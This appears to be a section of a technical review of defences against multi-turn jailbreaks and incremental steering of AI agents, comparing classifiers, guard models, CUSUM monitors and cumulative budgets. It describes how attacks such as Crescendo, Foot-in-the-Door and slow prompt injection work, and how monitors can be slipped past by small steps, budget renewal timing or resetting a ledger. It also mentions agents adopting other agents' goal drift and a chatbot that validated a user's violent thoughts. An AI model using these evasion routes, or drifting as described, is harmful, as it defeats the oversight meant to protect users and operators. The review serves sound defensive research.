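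| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical classifier | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same turn summaries, simply averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns only | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full conversation | 37.0% | 3.2% |

The most informative comparison is with averaging, which discards the order of the turns and the relations between them. With averaging, the classifier misses a further 16.5% of the jailbreaks. This is good evidence that the pattern across turns contains information missing from the individual turns.

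The comparison with general-purpose models is less even because the hierarchical classifier had trained on 98,626 conversations, which included many of the same attack strategies and sources of harmless conversation as the test. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that repeated parts of the training data, but this doesn't remove similarities in style.

The paper labels the four-turn version of Llama 3.3 70B "concatenation", but that version's results don't show how well joining the whole conversation would work. The full-conversation version checked the user's intent, the potential harm and known jailbreak patterns separately, then went with the majority of the three results. Its detection rate was barely higher, but the two versions also used the model differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading the whole conversation.

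The hierarchical classifier reads at most 24 turns, and it keeps the most recent ones when a conversation is longer. The test conversations averaged 9.3 turns, so most fitted within the limit, but the longest had 102. This limit is a particular problem for incremental steering because the opening request drops out first. The classifier then sees only a moving window of recent turns, which has the same weakness as a moving reference. A developer could address this by always including the original instruction in the classifier's input.

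### Giving the history to a standard guard model

Many developers already place a *guard model*, a downloadable general safety classifier, around a language model. It would be convenient if giving the guard model the earlier turns were enough to make it work for long conversations.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tried this with Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta. They gave it the full conversation and told it to consider how the user's requests were developing. The guard ran after each reply, and the system replaced any reply the guard labeled unsafe with a refusal. The guarded model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and seven automated attack methods each made multiple attempts to get harmful answers from it.

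Without protection, the attacks succeeded on 74.9% of the test requests on average. Llama Guard 3 reduced this to 55.1%, but its effect varied widely by attack. Against Foot-in-the-Door, which escalates through a chain of small commitments and is close to incremental steering, it cut the success rate from 80.8% to 25.8%. Against Chain-of-Attacks, which searches for a working series of questions and can backtrack, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.2%. The comparison doesn't include Llama Guard 3 applied to the latest message alone, so it can't show how much the history helped.

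Miah and colleagues' own defense, also called TRACE, reduced the average to 14.5%. It trains the protected model to write an assessment of the whole conversation before each reply. The model lists any of 11 signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or splitting up a task. It rates how plausible a harmless explanation is and, separately, how plausible a hostile one is. It then gives the conversation a score from 1 to 5, which determines what it does next:

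- At 1 or 2, it answers fully.
- At 3, it answers in general terms, without details that would help with the harmful goal.
- At 4 or 5, it declines.

The middle option is useful against incremental steering because it covers conversations that are heading toward harm even though the latest request is still acceptable. Under attack, the model answered fully 97% of the time at the first turn and declined 76% of the time by the seventh.

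The gap between TRACE and Llama Guard 3 comes from training as well as design. TRACE was trained on conversations from five of the seven attack methods, while Llama Guard 3 received only new instructions. Attacks using the other two methods succeeded against TRACE 20.0% and 19.2% of the time, which is worse than its average but better than any other defense in the comparison.

A low attack success rate can also come from refusing too much. Miah and colleagues trained another version with a simpler reward and without borderline harmless examples. Chain-of-Attacks succeeded against this version 3.3% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the full version. But this version also refused 36.7% of the harmless prompts in one test set, while the full version refused 7.0%. The full version answered 93.3% of sensitive but harmless prompts across two test sets, about the same as the unprotected model.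 These tests used single prompts, so they don't measure how often it would interrupt a long, legitimate conversation on a sensitive subject.

TRACE's assessment adds an average of 251 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 under attack. Someone who knows its written format could also try to manipulate the assessment.

### What length and wording can explain

If the harmful conversations in a dataset are consistently longer or shorter than the harmless ones, a detector can score well by counting turns, without recognizing harm. Mishra and colleagues avoided this problem in the tests described earlier by giving every generated conversation the same number of turns, but many datasets mix conversations of different lengths.

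Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, measured how much difference classifying the whole conversation can make. They generated 7,525 conversations of up to eight turns with Crescendo, an attack method that escalates over several turns. They represented each conversation as a path through embedding space and calculated features such as path length and net drift. Simple classifiers used these features to predict which attacks had succeeded.

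The classifiers achieved a near-perfect AUROC of 0.991, but they were mostly detecting which conversations had ended early. Attacks stopped as soon as they succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks continued to the turn limit. Removing the number of turns from the features made almost no difference, because path length grows with every turn and provides nearly the same information.

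When Ozmen and Majumdar used only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted at least that long, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They convert these scores into a separation d′, the distance between the two groups in standard deviations, by assuming that both groups follow normal distributions:

- d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function
- with length: d′ = 3.35
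- without length: d′ = 0.74

Since 0.74² is only about 5% of 3.35², they attribute the other 95% of the squared separation to length.

The remaining signal appears early, with AUROC still at 0.61 when only the first two turns were used. Llama Guard 4, a newer guard model, scored 0.49 on the first four turns, no better than chance. Ozmen and Majumdar see this as a reason to monitor the shape of a conversation before any harmful content appears.

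That may be useful, but the study only compares successful attacks with failed ones, so it doesn't establish that the same features would distinguish an attack from an ordinary conversation. Based on the reported percentages, the six-turn test also includes nearly all of the failed attacks but only about 640 of some 5,240 successful ones, so it describes only the slowest 12% of successes.

Conversation length could also affect the hierarchical classifier's results. The test conversations ranged from 2 to 102 turns, and one of the attack collections consists entirely of five-turn conversations. Hu and colleagues included long harmless conversations that resemble attacks in structure, which should reduce the problem. Testing a classifier that uses only the number of turns would be a simple way to measure how much of the problem remains.

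Wording can mislead in the same way. Researchers often generate attacks from templates or take them from a few collections, and each source has characteristic phrases. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that mostly count words and short phrases in a text without modeling its meaning. They used single prompts from nine collections, not conversations.

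The best of these classifiers came within one percentage point of a fine-tuned language model's F1 score when training and test prompts came from the same nine collections. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Every word-based classifier scored below 0.43 on prompts from five collections that weren't used in training.

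They also labeled 72% of the unfamiliar attacks harmless with high confidence. This is dangerous in a cascade, which escalates only the cases that its first classifier scores as suspicious or uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold in their two-stage cascade so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming, but this doesn't guarantee that it will flag as large a share of a new kind of attack.

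The full-transcript judge's perfect score in Mishra and colleagues' tests deserves similar caution, because it came from template-generated conversations and paraphrases of them. A better test would hold out whole collections of conversations and whole attack methods, and use the same range of lengths for harmful and harmless conversations.

### Whether a judge should see the history

Some researchers who use a model to evaluate conversations don't show it the earlier turns. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between four chatbots and users in psychological distress. GPT-5-mini then classified each reply by whether it made harm more likely, made it less likely or had little effect. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini a description of the scenario but withheld the conversation history so that it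 would assess each turn independently.

This is useful because earlier turns can bias the judge's verdict. A judge that has just read several bad replies may be too harsh on the next one, and researchers then can't tell where the conversation went wrong. For a safeguard, the greater danger is that the judge becomes too lenient. A long record of accepted requests can make another one look normal, much as past approvals make the current spending limit look justified. *Inherited Goal Drift*, discussed in the previous section, similarly found that agents often adopted a weaker agent's drift after reading its record. The user also writes much of the history and can use it to try to influence the judge.

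The opposing argument is that cumulative harm can't be detected without the earlier turns. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues themselves criticize evaluations that test isolated replies, and cite a real case in which a chatbot, over more than 5,000 messages, validated a user's thoughts of killing someone. The chatbots in their study received the full history, so the results can show at which stage of a crisis replies become harmful. But if a series of replies does harm only in combination, a judge that reads them one at a time could label each one neutral.

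This second argument is stronger for incremental steering. Independent verdicts help researchers locate a mistake, but a safeguard also has to catch cases where no single turn is the mistake.

The judge doesn't always need the entire history, though. In the spending example, it could read the original limit of $1,000 and the proposed limit of $10,800, without the 25 justifications between them. It would see the full change and avoid most of the persuasion. This doesn't work when the harm comes from the accumulated turns, as when a user collects facts about one person. The judge then has to read everything the assistant has disclosed, and will still miss anything the user obtained through a different account.

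A developer could also use two judges, one with the history and one without, and act if either flags a turn. The judge with the history can detect patterns across turns, and earlier turns can't influence the judge that doesn't read them. This requires an additional model call at every turn and produces more false alarms. If the judges flag 1% and 2% of harmless turns, together they will flag between 2% and 3%.

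## Adding up weak signals from turn to turn

A classifier that rereads the whole conversation at every turn has more to process each time. With a running score, the system avoids this by storing only a number between turns. At each turn, a detector rates the latest message or reply, and the system combines this rating with the stored number. If the result reaches a threshold, the system refuses, restricts its answer or alerts a person.

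Combining ratings from turn to turn helps against incremental steering only if several ratings too weak to act on separately can add up to one strong enough to act on. That depends on the formula that combines them and on whether the ratings contain any evidence of steering.

### Why an average doesn't work

The obvious formula is an average, perhaps with more weight on recent turns. But a weighted average can never exceed the highest score of any single turn. Let s₁ to sₙ be the turn scores, w₁ to wₙ their weights (none of them negative) and m the highest score. Then:

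- every score is at most m, so w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ ≤ m × (w₁ + … + wₙ)
- dividing both sides by the total weight gives: weighted average ≤ m

If every turn scores 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7, averaging the scores never triggers the alarm, however long the conversation is. A running average that gradually discounts older turns also fails, because it is a weighted average of the same scores and cannot exceed 0.5.

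In *Peak + Accumulation*, Corll (2026) tried a weighted average on nine handwritten attacks. Five of them scored between 0.3 and 0.5, well below the threshold of 0.7, even though every user turn contained suspicious wording.

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch some of these attacks, but it would also stop any conversation that opens with a mildly suspicious message scored 0.5, because the average after one turn is just that turn's score. An average depends on the proportion of suspicious turns, not their number.

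### Peak + Accumulation

Corll's alternative starts from the highest turn score and adds to it. It runs in a proxy, a program between an application and a language model that checks every request, and it doesn't need a language model of its own. The proxy looks for suspicious phrases in several categories, such as claims of authority or attempts to change the model's role. Each category has a weight, and a turn's score is the total weight of the categories it matches, up to 1. The conversation's score is:

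- score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + 0.15 × number of categories beyond the first + bonuses

The bonuses apply when scores rise over three or more consecutive turns, or when the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The proxy caps the total score at 1 and blocks the request if the total reaches 0.7.

Suppose four turns all score 0.5 in the same category. Their average is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.95, so the proxy blocks the request. If only one turn in four matches, with a score of 0.3, the result is 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25, or about 0.41, and the request goes through.

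The second term is a share, so it can't add more than 0.45 and, despite the method's name, doesn't keep accumulating. A conversation in which every turn matches gets the same amount after 20 turns as after two. Harmless turns also lower the share, as they did at the start of 15 of the 54 attacks that the formula missed in testing.

In that test of 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8% recall) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (a 1.20% false-positive rate). Nearly all the harmless conversations were real exchanges with ChatGPT. The false alarms came from exchanges such as role-play, creative writing and discussions of what AI can do.

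The attacks were much less realistic. Corll assembled 579 of them from sentences in existing adversarial prompts, sorted into four of the formula's own categories, so they contained the kind of wording that the proxy looks for. The results also depended heavily on how the weights happened to add up. Raising the weight on the share of matching turns from 0.375 to 0.4 increased recall from 77.4% to 89.8%, because two categories have a weight of 0.3 and a conversation that matches one of them at every turn then scores exactly 0.7.

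The formula caught none of the attacks in two other collections, which contain gradual escalation and social engineering in innocuous language. Corll treats these attacks as outside the scope of phrase matching and leaves them out of the main results, but they are the central case for incremental steering. If no message contains a suspicious phrase, every turn scores zero, and no formula for combining the scores can detect the attack.

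### The cumulative-sum test

Statisticians have a better-understood method for accumulating evidence, the cumulative-sum test or *CUSUM*, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. It keeps a total G, which starts at zero, and updates it at every turn t:

- G(t) = max(0, G(t − 1) + signal − allowance)
- the alarm sounds at the first turn where G(t) reaches A

The *allowance* is the amount of signal per turn that the system treats as normal. Only the excess adds to the total.

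Suppose A is 3 and the signal exceeds the allowance by 0.5 at every turn. G rises to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on, and the alarm sounds on turn six, even if no single turn stands out. But if the signal never exceeds the allowance, G stays at zero and the alarm never sounds. Someone who keeps each step small enough can therefore continue indefinitely, just as with a moving reference.

The zero in the formula prevents a long harmless period from offsetting later suspicious turns. Without it, 40 turns that were each 0.1 below the allowance would lower G to −4, and the same attack would need 14 turns to set off the alarm instead of six.

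Some systems do let credit from past successes build up. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store answers for reuse and count successes and failures to decide when to stop trusting an answer. Suppose the facts change and a stored answer's accuracy falls from 95% to 75%. Zhou and colleagues calculate that one such counter, which has no limit on accumulated credit, has at least an 89% chance of never discarding the answer.

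### How to set the allowance

Harmless conversations also produce some signal. If the allowance is lower than the average harmless signal, G tends to rise in every conversation and eventually causes a false alarm. If the allowance is too high, the signal from slow steering stays below it. The allowance should therefore lie between the harmless average and the average signal from the slowest steering the developer wants to catch. When both kinds of signal follow normal distributions with the same spread, the best choice is the midpoint.

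For example, if harmless turns average 0.2 and steering averages 0.4, the allowance should be 0.3. Steering then raises G by 0.1 per turn on average, and the alarm takes about 30 turns if A is 3. To catch steering that averages only 0.3, the developer would lower the allowance to 0.25. The alarm would then take about 60 turns. Harmless turns would also average 0.05 below the allowance instead of 0.1, so false alarms would become more common unless the developer also raised A.

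Real signals fluctuate, so some turns may exceed the allowance even when the average doesn't. An alarm is then possible, but it depends on an unusual run of high scores. Zhou and colleagues worked out how long detection takes as a function of N, the average number of harmless observations between false alarms:

- If the average signal after the change is above the allowance, the delay grows with the logarithm of N.
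- If it equals the allowance, the delay grows with the square of the logarithm.
- If it is below the allowance, the delay grows with a power of N, which is far slower detection when false alarms have to be rare.

One example is a stored answer whose failure rate rises from 5% to 25%. A counter that weights successes and failures equally is a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Both failure rates are below 0.5, so the counter is slow to detect the change. Giving each failure seven times the weight of a success is the same as setting the allowance at 0.125, between the two rates. With about 160,000 uses between false alarms, this version detects the change in 41 uses, 5.7 times faster than the equally weighted counter.

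For an agent's spending limit, the signal can be the size of each raise. The table shows an example with a starting limit of $1,000, an allowance of three percentage points per raise and an alarm at 20 points. The agent refuses the raise that sets off the alarm.

| Size of each raise | Added to G each time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | Stops the 3rd raise, at a limit of $1,210 |
| 5% | 2 | Stops the 10th raise, at $1,551 |
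| 4% | 1 | Stops the 20th raise, at $2,107 |
| 3% | 0 | Never stops; the limit is $5,892 after 60 raises |

With an allowance of zero, G would be the running total of all the raises, and any steady series of them would eventually set off the alarm, so the system would be enforcing a cumulative budget. This is practical for a spending limit, because a turn with no raise adds nothing. It doesn't work for a classifier that gives every harmless message a small positive score, since those scores would add up too.

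### Tests where the signal is weak

In *Amplify, Don't Create*, Corll (2026) tested CUSUM on a slow form of *prompt injection*, an attack that plants instructions in material an agent reads. Corll spread weak instructions through records of agents' work, usually four per record, and kept those that scored below the detector's single-event threshold of 0.50. Other records received harmless insertions for comparison.

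The allowance was about 0.43, the median score of a harmless event, so accumulation could help only with instructions that scored between about 0.43 and 0.50. Lower scores added nothing to the total, and scores of 0.50 or more set off the single-event alarm anyway.

On code repository tasks, some of the planted instructions fell within this range. The increase in the CUSUM total separated attacks from harmless insertions with an AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.417 for the increase in the highest single score. This suggests that accumulating scores helped, but the comparison includes only four attacks and six harmless records.

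On a broader set of actions, such as downloading files, the AUROC was 0.167. The attacks added nothing to the total, because the detector gave almost every action a score of about 0.42, harmful or not. Changing the allowance didn't help. Corll concludes that accumulation can only amplify an existing difference between harmful and harmless events.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports a similar failure on a larger scale, in which a CUSUM monitor caught 12.1% of successful attacks and flagged 15.1% of harmless conversations.

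### SafeDream

A better signal may be available inside the model. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply CUSUM to the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model that anyone can download. Before each reply, their system works as follows:

1. It takes the 3,584 activations from one layer of the model, chosen because that layer strongly affects whether the model refuses.
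2. It measures them along five directions associated with refusal and adds 64 other features that it has learned to extract.
3. A small network turns the result into a risk r between 0 and 1.
4. CUSUM adds up the log-odds of that risk, ln(r/(1 − r)), minus an allowance equal to the average in harmless conversations.

If the total is high but below the alarm level, the system predicts the model's safety state over the next three turns, eight times with user messages drawn from known attacks and eight times with harmless ones. A large gap between the two sets sets off an early alarm, on the reasoning that a few more attacking messages will make a big difference if the model is close to complying with an attack.

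Yan and colleagues measure how early an alarm comes by its *lead*, the number of turns between the alarm and the model's first harmful reply. They count a reply as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flag it. An alarm with a lead of zero is still in time, because the system checks the conversation before the model replies.

| Benchmark | Attacks caught | Average lead | Harmless conversations flagged |
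|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 1.11 turns | 7.9% |
| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 1.20 turns | 6.6% |
| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 1.06 turns | 8.0% |

SafeMTData is one of the two collections on which Peak + Accumulation detected no attacks. The attacks use innocuous language, so matching them against a list of phrases gives no signal to add up, but the model's activations evidently contain one. The order of the turns also matters, since shuffling them reduced SafeDream's AUROC on XGuard-Train from 0.908 to 0.633.

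CUSUM mainly prevented false alarms. Without it, the average lead on XGuard-Train rose to 1.49 turns and recall to 93.8%, but the false-positive rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%. The early warnings came largely from the simulated futures. Removing them cut the lead to 0.53 turns and recall to 75.4%.

The lead also depends on the definition of a harmful reply. If a flag from any one of the three classifiers is enough, the average lead becomes −1.53 turns, so the alarm comes about a turn and a half after the first harmful reply. SafeDream still had the best lead of the methods compared, but whether it warns in time depends on how much partial compliance matters. When a reply gives away one piece of a larger answer, counting a single flag as harmful may be the right definition.

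The false-positive rates would probably be higher in ordinary use. GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations to match the topics of the attacks. Yan and colleagues regenerated any in which a safety classifier flagged a turn, which removed the ones most likely to look suspicious.

The choice of allowance could also cause false alarms in long conversations. Because the allowance equals the harmless average, G does not tend to fall during a harmless conversation, and random variation will eventually carry it to any alarm level. This matters little in XGuard-Train, where attacks average about five turns and harmless conversations have similar lengths, but it could matter a great deal for an agent that works for days.

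SafeDream also requires access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a model from another developer usually can't use it. Yan and colleagues tested it on only one model, and each new model would need its own directions and training.

### Carrying forward more than a total

A system can also carry forward a verdict. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, have a language model rate each new request from 1 to 5. It also judges whether the conversation so far shows harmful intent and, in some cases, whether the last reply could help someone cause harm. The score for the current turn is:

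- score = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

R is the rating of the new request, and H combines the two verdicts from the previous turn. The verdicts count in full when the request looks harmless (R = 1) and not at all when it is plainly dangerous (R = 5). Earlier turns can therefore raise the score of a request that would pass by itself. The system adds a penalty if the score hasn't fallen over three consecutive turns. It answers normally up to a score of 2, answers with restrictions up to 3.5 and refuses above that. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in the conversation.

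Ma and colleagues tested THRD on two small models against two automated attack methods, X-Teaming and Tempest. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the set of requests. With THRD, they succeeded 0.2% to 4.0% of the time.

Most of this protection came from analyzing the content. In one test, removing the check on the conversation's history raised the attack success rate from 1.6% to 26.1%, while removing the permanent refusal raised it only to 5.2%. THRD is slow, taking about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on the researchers' hardware.

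Permanent refusal makes every false alarm more serious. If the system wrongly refused 1% of harmless turns, and these errors were independent, it would lock about 39% of harmless conversations within 50 turns. Ma and colleagues report that the protected models refused 12.4% and 18.8% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, each 2.8 percentage points more than without THRD. But these were single prompts, so the test didn't measure how often a long conversation ends early.

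X-Teaming conversations had at most seven turns, and in nearly all of them THRD first refused by the third turn. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may be harder to catch when they are spread over much longer conversations.

Another option is to let a neural network learn what to carry forward. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, turn each user message into an embedding and pass it to a recurrent network, which keeps a list of 2,048 numbers as its memory of the conversation. After each turn, the network updates every number in the list:

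- new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × candidate

The network learns to compute z, the fraction of the old memory to replace, and the candidate that replaces it. This update resembles the weighted average that failed earlier, except that the candidate depends on the old memory as well as the latest message. A second mildly suspicious message can therefore produce a stronger candidate than the first, and repetition can raise the score. A final classifier estimates the risk from both the memory and the latest message, so it can also react to a single obvious attack.

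In a test on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations, DeepContext caught 83% of the attacks (recall), and 86% of its alarms were correct (precision). This implies that it flagged about 3.5% of the harmless conversations. Its F1 score was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best of the other detectors. It detected attacks at turn 4.24 on average and took 19 milliseconds per turn on a graphics processor.

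A longer history may make a general-purpose guard model worse. In the same test, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 0.42 with the full conversation and 0.51 with only the last five turns. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that harmless early turns dilute the evidence.

Highflame, the company that makes DeepContext, ran these tests itself. It had trained the detector on 437,058 conversations, including other samples from three of the sources used in the test. Conversation length may also have helped the detector, because the attacks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations had a median of four. Albrethsen and colleagues don't report a test that controls for length.

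### Drift without an attacker

A running score needs a baseline for normal behavior, which may have to be estimated from a single conversation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested how well standard change detectors work under this constraint. The models tracked a changing state, such as a budget or a warehouse's stock, over 100-turn dialogues in which every turn had one correct answer. Nobody was attacking or steering the models. In some dialogues the questions became harder at scheduled turns, and the detectors had to detect the resulting fall in accuracy.

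Şenol developed cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rules on GPT-4o-mini and then applied them unchanged to two other models. The rules detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama-3 70B and in 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. Detection was low partly because the monitor averaged results over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40. In two of the three schedules, the first change came earlier, at turn 34.

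In these dialogues, the models worked from a verified summary of the current state. Monitoring was even harder when they worked from the full conversation history, which made them much less accurate. Their accuracy began to fall at turn 1, before the detectors could measure a baseline, and it fell even in the dialogues meant to show normal behavior. In most configurations, no accuracy threshold could then keep false alarms to 5%.

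Steering that begins with the first message can cause the same problem, because a baseline measured from that conversation will already include it. A developer can avoid this by setting the allowance from other conversations, as SafeDream does, although what is normal for one user or task may be unusual for another.

Şenol later tried a CUSUM that used the first 30 turns as its baseline and could raise an alarm soon afterwards. It detected 14 of 18 changes with Llama-3 70B, but it also raised false alarms in 3 of the 12 dialogues where the difficulty hadn't changed. The better design helped, but the threshold set on GPT-4o-mini didn't fully transfer to Llama-3.

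All these rules monitored whether the answers were correct, information a deployed system usually doesn't have. Signals that don't need the correct answer were less useful. With the full history, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08 over the dialogue, while the similarity between repeated replies to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A monitor that added up drops in the stability of replies would therefore have missed the fall in accuracy.

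A single conversation also has too few turns to reveal small falls in accuracy reliably. Suppose a model is normally right 80% of the time, and a monitor checks its accuracy over 20 turns. Accuracy must fall by at least 24 percentage points for the monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the monitor checks repeatedly from turn 34 to turn 100 and corrects for the repeated checks, the fall must be at least 38 points. Accuracy in Şenol's dialogues fell by 10 to 30 points.

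Combining dialogues makes smaller changes detectable. In simulations, the detectors could only detect a fall of about 50 points from one dialogue, but they could detect a fall of 10 from 18 dialogues together. This could help a company notice that all copies of an agent are drifting in the same way, for example after a change to a shared policy. It would do little to protect a single agent that someone is steering, because the other 17 conversations would hide the change.

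## Setting a budget for total change

A cumulative budget limits the total change over a series of turns, while a running score measures how suspicious those turns look. The budget applies regardless of motive, so it limits an attacker and a manager who keeps asking for a little more equally.

The mechanism is a ledger. A program outside the agent gives every proposal a price p and adds up the prices of the proposals the agent has accepted:

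- total after n acceptances = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ
- if the next proposal would take the total above the budget B, the program refuses it or sends it to a person

### Choosing the price

A convenient measure of change in a spending limit is |ln(new/old)|, the size of the change in its logarithm. Suppose the budget for total change is ln 1.5, or 0.405. Each 10% raise uses 0.095, so four raises use 0.381 and take the limit from $1,000 to $1,464. A fifth would bring the total to 0.477, so the program rejects it.

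A budget measured in percentage points would be looser. A budget of 50 points allows 50 raises of 1%, which together turn $1,000 into $1,645. With logarithms, splitting a raise makes no difference, because two raises of 10% use the same amount of the budget as one of 21%.

Some measures of change let a proposer use less of the budget by splitting a change into steps. If the measure were the squared logarithm of the ratio between the new and old limits, raising a limit by 50% at once would use 0.164, but reaching the same limit in ten equal percentage steps would use only 0.016. To prevent this, the parts of a change must never add up to less than the whole. Any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality meets this requirement, but cosine distance between embeddings does not. Nor does a measure that exempts small changes. If raises below 1% are exempt, a proposer can reach any limit without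 using the budget.

### Path length or net drift

This ledger counts cuts as well as raises, so it caps path length. Suppose the agent raises the limit from $1,000 to $1,100 and cuts it back, twice. The limit is back where it started, but the four changes have used 0.381, or 94% of the budget. The largest raise the agent can still accept is about 2.5%.

A net-drift budget would ignore the reversed changes and still allow the full 50%. Both budgets keep the final limit at or below $1,500, since net drift can't exceed path length. If only the final state matters, the path-length budget blocks legitimate changes for no benefit.

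A path-length budget is useful when even a temporary change can cause harm. An agent that briefly had permission to read the payroll file may still have the contents after the company withdraws the permission. An agent whose spending limit rises for an hour can make a large payment in that hour, and if the limit then falls back, a check on net drift will allow the same thing the next day. A path-length budget eventually prevents these repeated raises because it counts each change even if it is later reversed. The company could make the budget less strict by no longer counting a reversed raise if payment records show that the agent never spent above the old limit.

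### What renewal does to the guarantee

A budget that never renews will eventually block an agent whose work legitimately changes, but one that renews every month caps only the rate of change, not the total. A moving reference has the same weakness. If each month allows a rise of 50%, a $1,000 limit could grow to $1,000 × 1.5⁶, or about $11,400, in six months and to about $130,000 in a year without exceeding any month's budget.

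Renewing the budget on a fixed date also lets a proposer use one month's budget on the last day of the month and the next month's on the following day. The limit could then rise by 125% in two days. A budget that covers any 30-day period prevents this, but the total change still grows from period to period.

To cap the total, the company can keep a second ledger that never renews, or check each new limit against the original as well. It could also spread the budget of ln 1.5 evenly over 12 months. This allows raises of about 3.4% a month and keeps the year's total within 50%, but the agent may need more in some months.

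### Composition in differential privacy

The best-developed theory of cumulative budgets comes from *differential privacy*, a method of releasing statistics about a group while revealing little about any one person. A program adds random noise to each answer. The parameter ε limits how much one person's record can affect the result. Changing the record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, which is about 1.105 when ε = 0.1. Many versions also allow a small probability δ that the loss of privacy exceeds this limit.

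One noisy answer reveals little, but someone who asks the same question many times can average out the noise. Composition theorems limit the combined loss from a series of queries. The basic theorem simply adds:

- total ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ
- total δ = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₖ

The advanced theorem gives a smaller total for a long series. For k queries that each have the same ε and δ, and an additional failure probability δ′ that the analyst chooses:

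- total ε = k × ε × (e^ε − 1) + ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ′))
- total δ = k × δ + δ′

For 100 queries with ε = 0.1, the basic total is 10, and the advanced total is about 6.31 if δ′ is one in a million. The advanced total is lower because the noise makes some answers misleading about a given person, so the losses partly cancel. With the same ε and δ′, the advanced formula gives a lower total than simple addition only after about 35 queries.

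Both theorems let the analyst choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. But they assume that somebody has fixed the number of queries and every value of ε and δ in advance. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, removed this assumption, which brings the theory closer to incremental steering, where the proposer can choose the size of each step and when to stop. They defined two tools:

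- A *privacy filter* starts with a fixed budget and tells the analyst after each query whether to continue or halt. With probability at least 1 − δ, it halts the series before the loss exceeds the budget.
- A *privacy odometer* has no preset budget. It reports a running upper limit on the loss, and with probability at least 1 − δ that limit is correct after every query.

Rogers and colleagues proved that simple addition remains valid for both tools. The advanced formula isn't valid if the analyst just inserts the values of ε used so far. It doesn't account for the fact that an analyst who can choose when to stop might wait until the loss happens to be unusually high.

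They also constructed a valid filter whose limit grows at the same rate as the advanced formula's, but with larger constants. Suppose the budget is 6.31, each query has ε = 0.1 and the failure probability is again one in a million. Their filter halts after 54 queries, whereas simple addition allows 63, and the advanced formula allows 100 if the analyst fixes the number of queries beforehand. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) constructed filters that essentially match the advanced formula.

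An odometer must be less precise than a filter in some settings, because its bound must hold wherever the analyst stops. Rogers and colleagues' odometer is looser than the advanced formula by at most a factor of √(log log n), where n is the number of records. The gap disappears when δ is much smaller than 1/n, as it usually is in practice.

These guarantees also depend on an up-to-date ledger. In *Elephants Do Not Forget* (2024), the researchers replaced a used-up budget file with an earlier copy that still showed the full budget. This let them repeat queries past the cap and average out the noise, which made their estimates of the true answers more accurate.

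### Where plans and permissions differ

A ledger for an agent works like a privacy filter that uses simple addition, but several assumptions behind the privacy guarantee do not hold for plans and permissions.

In differential privacy, ε has the same meaning for every query and is calculated from the amount of noise added. Nobody has a comparable unit for plans or permissions. A company can decide that calendar access adds 0.05 to the total and bank account access adds 0.3, but no theorem connects these numbers to the harm an agent could do.

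The advanced formula also relies on random losses that partly cancel. When somebody steers an agent, the accepted changes can all go in the same direction, so the company has no reason to expect cancellation and has to use the full sum.

Another difference is that an analyst can use a differentially private answer in any way without further loss of privacy, as long as they don't go back to the data. With permissions, nearly all of the harm comes from what the agent does after receiving them.

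Most importantly, the combined privacy loss is never more than the sum of the separate losses. Permissions have no such limit, and two that each use little of the budget can be very dangerous together.

### A ledger for disclosures

Information that an assistant reveals is closer to the original subject of privacy budgets. Mishra and colleagues use an *information accumulation graph* to keep track of it, and this graph supplies the disclosure signal in their tests of multi-turn attacks. Every person, organization or place that the assistant mentions becomes an entry with a list of attributes, such as a person's employer, location and schedule. Each attribute has a weight that depends on its sensitivity:

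| Sensitivity | Weight |
|---|---|
| Public | 0.05 |
| Internal | 0.10 |
| Confidential | 0.20 |
| Restricted | 0.35 |

For entry k, let wₖ be the total weight of what the assistant has disclosed, Wₖ the weight of a complete profile and aₖ the fraction of attributes disclosed. The score is:

- score = (w₁a₁² + w₂a₂² + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …)

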